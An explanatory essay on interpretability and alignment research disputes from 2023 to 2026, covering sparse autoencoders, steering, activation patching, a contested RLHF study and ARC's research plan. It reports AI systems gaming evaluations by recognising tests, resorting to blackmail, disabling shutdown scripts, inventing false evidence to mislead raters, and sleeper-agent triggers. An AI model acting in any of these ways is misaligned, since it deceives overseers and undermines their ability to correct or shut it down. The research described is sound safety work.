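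A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. Its first half converts the list of numbers into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its second half has a fixed pattern of activity for each feature. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results, in an attempt to rebuild the original list. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

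reconstruction error + *λ* × number of active features

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, and *λ* is the penalty for using one more feature.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly from the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at strength 5. The second way has a lower training loss because it uses one feature fewer. If the activity were (3.1, 4), using the third feature alone would leave an error of about 0.006, but its loss would still be lower as long as *λ* was larger than that error.

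An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers try to interpret each one by finding what the texts that activate it have in common. They also have to assume that the model really uses the description with the fewest features. If the model in the example was combining the first two concepts, the SAE's third feature represents a concept that wasn't there, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

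Researchers often have another AI describe each feature and predict where it will be active in new text, then score the predictions. Averaging these scores over all the features can mislead, because an SAE with thousands of clear features that respond to rare word pairs would score very well even if a few unintelligible features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the total number of active features. Two features that are each active on 10% of words incur the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Google DeepMind's team found that an extra penalty on very active features removed most of them and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

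In April 2024, eight months after Segerie's post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs.

### The critic changes his mind

Segerie reviewed his post around the end of 2024 and gave each of its claims a rough probability of having been right. He was still happy to have written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect". SAEs had surprised him most. Some friends had tried the idea earlier without success, and he admitted he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features.

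He still doubted that such a list would show a model to be safe. He cited an SAE that captured only 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and thought a model rebuilt from it would be very poor. He also gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger. If researchers train the SAE on text without the trigger, no feature for the hidden behaviour will appear.

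Segerie now thought he had been slightly too strong in calling the use of interpretability to audit models for deception "out of reach", and suggested saying instead that such audits are much simpler without it. He was more than 90% sure that he had been right about prediction. He gave less than a 10% chance to his claim that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish, because he no longer expected it to make models much more capable. He kept his view of priorities, and believed that companies' safety policies and tests for dangerous capabilities had reduced risk more than interpretability had.

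He also said he couldn't name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic problem, although he mentioned a company's claim to have steered a model better with SAEs. DeepMind's researchers were about to publish a test of a similar question.

### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make possible something that was otherwise hard to do. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability and where SAEs seemed to have an advantage.

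The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful requests to the Gemma 2 9B model. An ordinary probe, like those used to look for latent knowledge, can learn this from labelled examples. But it can use every number in the model's activity, so it might rely on coincidences in the training data. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick the ones that matter, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

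To test this, they trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and then tried them on 3,850 from different sources. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, and put some harmful text inside harmless requests. The second set used tricks that weren't in the first.

| | Tricks in the training prompts | Tricks in the unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
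| Harmful request, disguised | Four jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a role in a television show | Two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless request containing harmful text | Count the words in the text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

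The SAEs were losing information, which was part of the problem. The researchers trained another ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. This lowered the score by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers discovered this when a question-mark feature proved to be one of the best at separating the harmless prompts from the rest. They then corrected the data, which made the comparison harder for SAEs, because an ordinary probe trained on the flawed data would probably have learned the same shortcut.

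This was a single task, and the ordinary probe did so well that an SAE could hardly have beaten it. Smith and colleagues weren't sure what had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or their SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts. They said their result alone wouldn't have changed their plans.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in data, the SAEs' one success in DeepMind's test. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones, and warned that a lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful. This evidence isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both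 projects. Smith and colleagues also cited other groups' poor results with SAEs for removing knowledge from a model and for steering its behaviour, which became a separate dispute. They decided to give SAE research lower priority, and guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

### DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts but still left large errors. When researchers disabled one part of a model to see what it did, other parts often compensated. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, which gave researchers much more to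 explain.

The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. It picks a "proxy task", a related problem in today's models where it can measure success. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and usually checks after about two weeks whether an idea shows promise. In hindsight, the team thought it had lost much of 2024 to reducing the SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing what a given level of error meant for practical use.

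Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

A small team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then used steering, which changes a model's activity while it runs. They compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to get a pattern representing awareness of being tested, and subtracted that pattern during the tests. After this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Years of work on SAEs, aimed partly at finding cleaner patterns, had produced no better way to do this.

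The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. DeepMind's researchers consider today's alignment tests highly contrived. They acknowledge that the pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, though they doubt it. The choice of pattern also matters, because several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. A team that kept whichever pattern produced the most misbehaviour could make almost any model look bad. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the original 0%.

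The steering experiment is also the best evidence against Segerie's rule that people could do better without interpretability. A capable model can often tell a constructed test from real use, so it is hard to fix the problem by writing better tests, and DeepMind's team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better than steering. But the experiment needed very little understanding of the model. DeepMind's team classes it as using a model's internals for control, which is different from explaining them.

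Another of the team's examples supports Segerie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They had planned to look inside the model only if simpler methods failed, and never had to. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

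### What a practical approach could lose

A proxy task can stop measuring what researchers care about. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model thinks "I should lie now", which could score very well yet miss every lie from a model that plans more subtly. The team recommends that researchers keep asking how a task might mislead them, and change the task when it does. Reward models can similarly stop measuring human preferences.

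Ngo returned to his 2023 argument in a comment on the new plan. He thought that asking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer researchers away from important discoveries, and invited readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning that way. He worried that research on suppressing models' awareness of being tested, for example, could drift from trying to make models more aligned to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He wrote that everyone seemed to have given up, though he later attributed this to writing quickly and in some frustration.

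Shah answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that monitoring models' reasoning and similar methods could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. He added that people might not know in advance that they had succeeded. Ngo considered this a serious drawback because he wanted a scientific understanding that would let people know beforehand whether a system was safe.

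Shah was also surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah argued that in a complicated situation, the chance of success usually follows an S-shaped curve as conditions improve. Small improvements hardly matter at either end of the curve, but many ordinary measures should help in the middle, where the outcome is uncertain. He therefore found it odd to believe both that catastrophe is far from certain and that modest work doesn't reliably help. He allowed for exceptions, such as a world in which people can't tell which changes are improvements.

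DeepMind's team accepted part of Ngo's complaint. It agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and said its members disagreed about how many. But it thought too many already did, because researchers enjoy that kind of work. It answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up, and conceded that in a strict sense it was.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is the DeepMind team's best example, but it doesn't entirely fit the team's advice. It started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that practical tasks are useful as a final check but not much help during the research itself, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. The team replied that Lindsey's group is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks because it has unusually good judgement and early access to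 new models, advantages that most researchers lack.

Four days later, Leo Gao, who had measured overoptimisation in RLHF, argued for continuing the original project in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought that claims that it had failed were exaggerated, and that researchers were finding simpler explanations that matched what models compute. He cited his own group's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models to use few internal connections so that people can trace them more easily. He also thought that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening when something looks wrong. ARC is pursuing an even more ambitious kind of explanation, from which people could deduce how a network will behave.

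Christopher Potts of Stanford had made a related point that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thought it might be reasonable to improve models first and look for deeper theories later, as some sceptics prefer, but said that anyone with that view should hope others were trying the opposite. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, argued that each had noticed something important and missed something else. It agreed with the practical side that progress has to start from real behaviour and data.

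The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and says it would be delighted if a complicated method succeeded at a practical task. The two sides disagree mainly about how to judge progress before that happens. The team wants even ambitious projects to show results on practical tasks, whereas Gao counts simpler and more faithful explanations as progress.

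### Did the critique change anyone's course?

DeepMind's new approach resembles Segerie's advice in several ways. He had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected from interpretability, and the *Pragmatic Vision* is such a plan. It advises researchers to try prompting before more elaborate methods, and it accepts that complete reverse-engineering is a poor bet for most of them.

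But there is little sign that Segerie caused the change. Nanda knew the argument before it appeared in 2023, and his team still spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team says it changed course because SAEs failed at practical tasks and newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly. Segerie isn't among the ten people the team names as having made its points earlier and influenced its thinking, though it adds that there were probably many others.

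Those ten include Shah, Greenblatt and Stephen Casper, first author on the RLHF survey. Shah and Greenblatt had replied to Segerie's post, and Shah's reply already recommended practical tasks because they keep researchers honest. Segerie had begun his investigation by rereading a series of posts in which Casper criticised the field for studying toy examples and producing nothing that engineers used. So Segerie and DeepMind's team partly drew on the same critic. Segerie's post may have helped spread these ideas, but the team would have encountered them without it.

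Others had doubted the field for longer. One sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in machine learning safety, commented that DeepMind's disappointment was "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic also thanked Nanda for explaining the decision, since "most people pivot quietly".

The DeepMind team all but gave up on complete reverse-engineering, persuaded more by its own experiments than by critics who had said it wouldn't pay off. Researchers elsewhere have taken the objection into account and continued their work. Segerie's claim about deception has held up less well. By 2025 researchers had used SAEs to help uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and Lindsey's team had examined deception in Claude Opus 4.5. The hidden-goal exercise was easier than a real audit would be, because the investigators could search documents that included some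 of the suspicious ones used to train the model.

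## When the evidence for an objection is itself challenged, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority partly because other groups had reported poor results with them. But critics' experiments can also have bugs or measure the wrong thing. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers re-examined three well-known critical results, one about RLHF and two about interpretability.

### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

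Casper and colleagues had warned that RLHF could reward a model for fooling its raters. In earlier experiments on misleading AI, researchers had told models to deceive people, trained them on bad behaviour or used rewards designed to be exploited, so a sceptic could say that ordinary training would never have this effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show that it could, using what they called "a standard RLHF pipeline". (Jiaxin Wen later led the work on Internal Coherence Maximization.)

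In one task, Wen and colleagues trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

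People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged the story answers could consult the story but had only three minutes for each answer. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. The table shows how often the judges approved a wrong answer.

| Task | Reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
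| Story questions | General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers than before, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

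Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to extend this work, not criticise it. When they ran the public code, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model that Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions. The code suggested why, as they explained in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

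The model being trained received only the beginning of each story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the code cut them to fit a limit of 482. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. In those cases the model could only guess and make its guess sound convincing.

The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. If a wrong answer came with a better-sounding quotation, the reward model would probably favor it.

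In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues were less sure that this mattered, and said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues had checked their training procedure by rewarding correct answers directly. The model then became more accurate and misled people much less often. But this check couldn't reveal a fault in the reward model's input, because it replaced the reward model with the true answers.

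Chandna and colleagues corrected the version of the story task that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't read texts that long. They also asked the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

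Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they then hid the story again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing story therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the original instructions must also have contributed to the reward hacking. Their claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information goes further than this test supports. They also argued that a result that disappears after such small changes is fragile whatever the cause, which seems right.

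They admitted that their evidence was partial. Each run took eight powerful processors about three days, and they didn't retrain the model on the other two versions of the experiment or repeat the study with people. They accepted that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this had already happened in real products trained on users' ratings. They doubted only that this experiment showed how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, which uses feedback from hired raters.

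Chandna and colleagues first wrote to Wen in late 2024 and sent more results in June 2025. They published their post about a year after the first contact and let Wen and colleagues add a reply. Wen and colleagues answered that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They said they had withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document, and had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They also said that shortened texts were common in popular training software, but agreed that the leading companies probably had the resources to use longer ones. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but recognised that people might draw the line between intended and unintended deception differently.

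This defence would suit a study of what badly flawed supervision can do, but the paper presented its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" and didn't mention that the reward model never saw the story. The reward model therefore had less information than the human evaluators it was supposed to represent, who could at least look up a quotation. This makes the story experiments weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is less certain than it was, but nobody has overturned it.

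### A concept the network may not use

Interpretability researchers use activation patching to investigate where a network stores a concept. They run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activity of one component, then insert that activity while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark.

One component can hold many concepts, so researchers also patch a single direction, meaning a particular combination of the component's numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from a group at Stanford, finds such a direction by training, adjusting it until patching it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

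Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the network doesn't normally use it. Suppose a component's activity is just two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it doesn't affect any later part of the network. Changing the second would change the network's answer, but it is 0 for both landmarks. Patching either number alone therefore leaves the answer unchanged.

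Patching the diagonal direction, which combines the two equally, moves the Colosseum's activity, (−1, 0), along the diagonal until it is as far along as the Eiffel Tower's, (1, 0). It ends up at (0, 1). The second number has gone from 0 to 1, which changes the answer through a route that the network never used for either sentence. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the changed answer that the diagonal stores the landmark. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

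Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, on a task where the model chooses between "Mary" and "John". DAS picked out a direction that seemed to record which name came first, in a layer that earlier work had found almost irrelevant to the task. They argued that such directions probably exist in many layers of this type. These directions might also explain why other researchers were able to edit a fact by changing a layer that didn't seem to store it. But Makelov and colleagues didn't reject patching altogether. Elsewhere in GPT-2, DAS found a direction for the same information that passed their further checks.

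Two months later, the Stanford group objected to the test for an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the later network, then patches again. If most of the patching effect disappears, the direction counts as an illusion. The group argued that a direction the network uses could fail this test, and tried to show it with a toy network from the original paper.

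The toy network takes an input *x* and computes three numbers, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *h*₃ clearly carries the answer. When the input is 1, patching in *h*₃ from a run with input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. But raising *h*₂ by 1 and lowering *h*₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of *h*₃ has a part that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues removed that part and got an output of 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

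That figure depends on the direction's length. Patching normally requires a direction of length 1, but Wu and colleagues shortened theirs by removing part of it and didn't scale it back. With the length restored, the output is 5 again and *h*₃ passes the test. In a footnote to their reply, Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does restore the length, but they wrongly say that this makes the effect look more illusory. Wu and colleagues' general point doesn't depend on the example, since a direction that a network uses can still contain a part it doesn't read.

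Their criticism of the experiments was stronger. Patching the supposedly illusory direction in GPT-2 switched the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, so they concluded that DAS had found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had relied more on how far the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. By that measure, a patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 has an effect of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work for any others.

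Wu and colleagues also repeated the names experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with 4% of answers switched in the disputed layer and 70% in the best location, so the two groups agreed about what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues accepted that the disputed kind of direction would be common, called the critique "extremely valuable" and thanked its three authors for comments on a draft.

When the critique, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR, it had a fourth author, Atticus Geiger, who had led the work on DAS and co-written the reply. Its full title still contained the word "illusion". Christopher Potts, another co-author of the reply, has since said that the structure DAS found is mathematically real, and that the disagreement is about whether it matters. If no ordinary input can activate a pathway in the network, a researcher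 can still use that pathway to control the model, but it is little evidence of how the model normally reaches its answers.

Defenders of DAS accept that the phenomenon behind the objection occurs, but they continue to use the method. Researchers are still finding problems with patching more generally. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call patching the primary tool of mechanistic interpretability and examine interactions between components that it can hide.

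### Can sparse autoencoders steer a model?

A year after defending DAS, Zhengxuan Wu and several of the same colleagues criticized steering with SAEs, which means turning up one of an SAE's features so that the model brings a concept into whatever it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of getting the same result, using 500 concepts and two sizes of the Gemma 2 model.

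An AI judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For example, in a later study, researchers asked a steered model how to say "good evening" in French while turning up a feature for alcohol. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir", then warned against drinking too much. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

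| Method | Larger model, middle layer | Larger model, later layer | Average over both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Some simple methods did even worse than SAEs. Steering with an ordinary probe, for instance, averaged 0.098. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but didn't improve steering.

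Wu and colleagues accepted that the features' labels were partly to blame and suggested repeating the test with better ones. Another AI had written the labels, which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, turning the feature up will produce the wrong concept however well the SAE works.

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov gave a partial answer four months later in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They distinguished features that respond to a concept in the text from features that make the model write about it, and found that only the second kind steer well. This would explain why choosing the features that best detect a concept hadn't helped.

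Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took up the suggestion about labels. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

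With these labels, SAEs scored roughly 0.6 on several forums, about as well as LoRA had in AxBench and up from the SAEs' original 0.14 to 0.19 on the same model. Random features with their old labels still scored about as badly as before. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, so the matching seems to account for most of the improvement.

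However, Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAE scores with LoRA's published score and did not run LoRA on the new concepts. The new concepts may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. AxBench had tested a random sample of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. A fair comparison would train LoRA on "baseball" and the other new labels.

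Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, and wrote that Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all features in AxBench. But Wu and colleagues had reported choosing the best strength for each concept, so separate tuning probably explains little of the improvement, although Jørgensen and Hansen used more responses to choose the strength.

They did find faults in AxBench's judging. In one case, a model steered towards Spain wrote a comment in Spanish and a program that printed "Hola mundo", but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. A small trial with students produced no clear evidence that the AI judge favoured one steering method over another.

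Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but they describe the paper more cautiously as a partial rebuttal. Prompting still beat SAEs, and the method didn't work well on a Llama model. They regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, which makes it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product. The objection that SAEs are bad at steering was therefore too broad, but developers still have better ways to control a model. Researchers are also still working on how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores doesn't give the best steering.

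### What made an answer possible

| Disputed evidence | Time to a published answer | Main concessions | Shared material |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF made models mislead people | More than a year | Critics of the study: the general worry stands. Wen and colleagues: the boundary of "unintended" is debatable. | Training code and a starting model |
| DAS found an illusory direction | Two months | Wu and colleagues: such directions will be common. | Code and the same GPT-2 task |
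| SAEs were bad at steering | Four months for a partial answer, 16 for the reply on labels | Wu and colleagues: poor labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen: prompting is still better. | A public benchmark, models and SAEs |

Wu and colleagues could answer Makelov and colleagues quickly because much of their reply was algebra and its experiments used a small model. Retraining a language model took Chandna and colleagues much longer, and they waited days for computer time even to test their scripts.

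Shared code mattered most in the dispute over RLHF, because nobody could have discovered from the paper alone that the reward model's input never included the story. A common benchmark helps in a different way, by letting later researchers try to improve a particular score without first arguing about how to measure success. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring and changed its concepts, which made the old and new scores harder to compare.

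Neither code nor a benchmark could settle whether the critics' conclusions were justified. Wen and Chandna agree that the reward model didn't see the story, but disagree about whether it was realistic to train it that way. Makelov and Wu got almost the same results from GPT-2 but labeled them differently.

Chandna and colleagues measured only the trained model's accuracy and reward, and did not repeat the original study's 150 hours of human evaluation. Someone still needs to show people the corrected model's wrong answers, with the same three-minute limit, and test whether those answers are still more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training. The result could change the verdict on RLHF.

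## ARC's plan to explain neural networks: objections of 2025 and answers of 2026

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its research plan. He explained why in three LessWrong posts in April and May 2025. His objections concerned methods that nobody had built yet, so they couldn't be tested by running code, as some objections to RLHF and sparse autoencoders could. The fullest answer came more than a year later, after ARC had changed the plan.

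### Predicting a network's behaviour by deduction

ARC never found a training method that guarantees an honest report about the diamond in the vault. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the ELK report, ARC hoped instead to learn why a model usually does well, so that it could raise an alarm when the model seemed to do well for some other reason, such as a hacked camera.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), which announced Christiano's return as executive director in August 2026, describes a broader plan. ARC wants to explain what a network does during training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then train it against those predictions. Ordinary training can't penalise misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects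 that the year is 2032.

Developers could search for such failures by running the model on random inputs and having a second AI, a catastrophe detector, check each output, but this is impractical if failures are very rare. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a detector that raises the alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one case would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

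ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, but an algorithm could use it to make predictions. ARC therefore still wants the near-complete understanding that DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing.

A tiny network shows how one can estimate an output without running anything. Draw two inputs, *x* and *y*, independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network replaces negative inputs with 0, subtracts one from the other, and replaces a negative result with 0:

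output = max(0, max(0, *x*) − max(0, *y*))

Deducing the average output starts with max(0, *x*), which has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, as does max(0, *y*). The difference max(0, *x*) − max(0, *y*) has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. A quarter of the time, both inputs are negative and the difference is exactly 0. Averaging about 120 random runs would typically be as accurate. The deduction improves if one also tracks cumulants, numbers that measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. It also improves in wide networks, where each unit adds up many inputs and the total is closer to bell-shaped.

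ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the word. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the usual rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. In the post's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 10,000 numbers and finds that 5,100 score +1 and 4,900 score −1. A sampler would estimate 200/10,000 = 0.02. A mechanistic estimator starts at 0, because nothing suggests that either score is more common, and corrects only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. The mechanistic estimate is much closer here, since mathematicians have proved that the two scores balance out in the long run.

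### Why the plan had gone unwritten

Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi noticed that many of its main questions weren't written down anywhere. He volunteered to write about them, and ARC supported the idea. But he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best, so he kept waiting until he understood it better. He apologised for the delay and called it a big part of the reason ARC had published so little about its plans. He finished the posts only after leaving, when his memory of the details was already fading, and warned that they probably misrepresented some of ARC's views.

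An outsider could hardly have raised these objections earlier, because there was little to object to. Matolcsi thought ARC deserved credit for having a plan at all, since most interpretability researchers couldn't say how their work would solve alignment. He gave the most ambitious version of ARC's plan about a 0% chance of working, and said that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%.

### Facts that have no explanation

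ARC's plan rests on the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi doubted this even for pure mathematics. For example, ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which is about grids of +1s and −1s, even though mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true.

Language models worried Matolcsi more. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because Obama won an election in 2008, and nobody can find the causes of that win inside GPT-2. ARC would have to accept some such patterns, which it called empirical regularities, as unexplained facts about the training data. But if it accepted in the same way that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, it would have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi knew of no rule for separating the two cases, and came to suspect that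 finding one was the plan's central question. He said ARC kept postponing it.

ARC planned to search for explanations automatically while the model trained, using a fixed percentage of the training compute. Matolcsi saw no way to make the search use that compute on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people.

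He also raised the practical problem that companies might stop training models from scratch and only refine an old one, in which case ARC would have missed the start of training. He thought ARC might then have to ask a company to start again. The 2026 plan still depends on observing training from the start. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that monitoring the training process is necessary, because cryptography suggests that nobody could recover everything a model has learned from the finished network.

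### Probabilities too small to use

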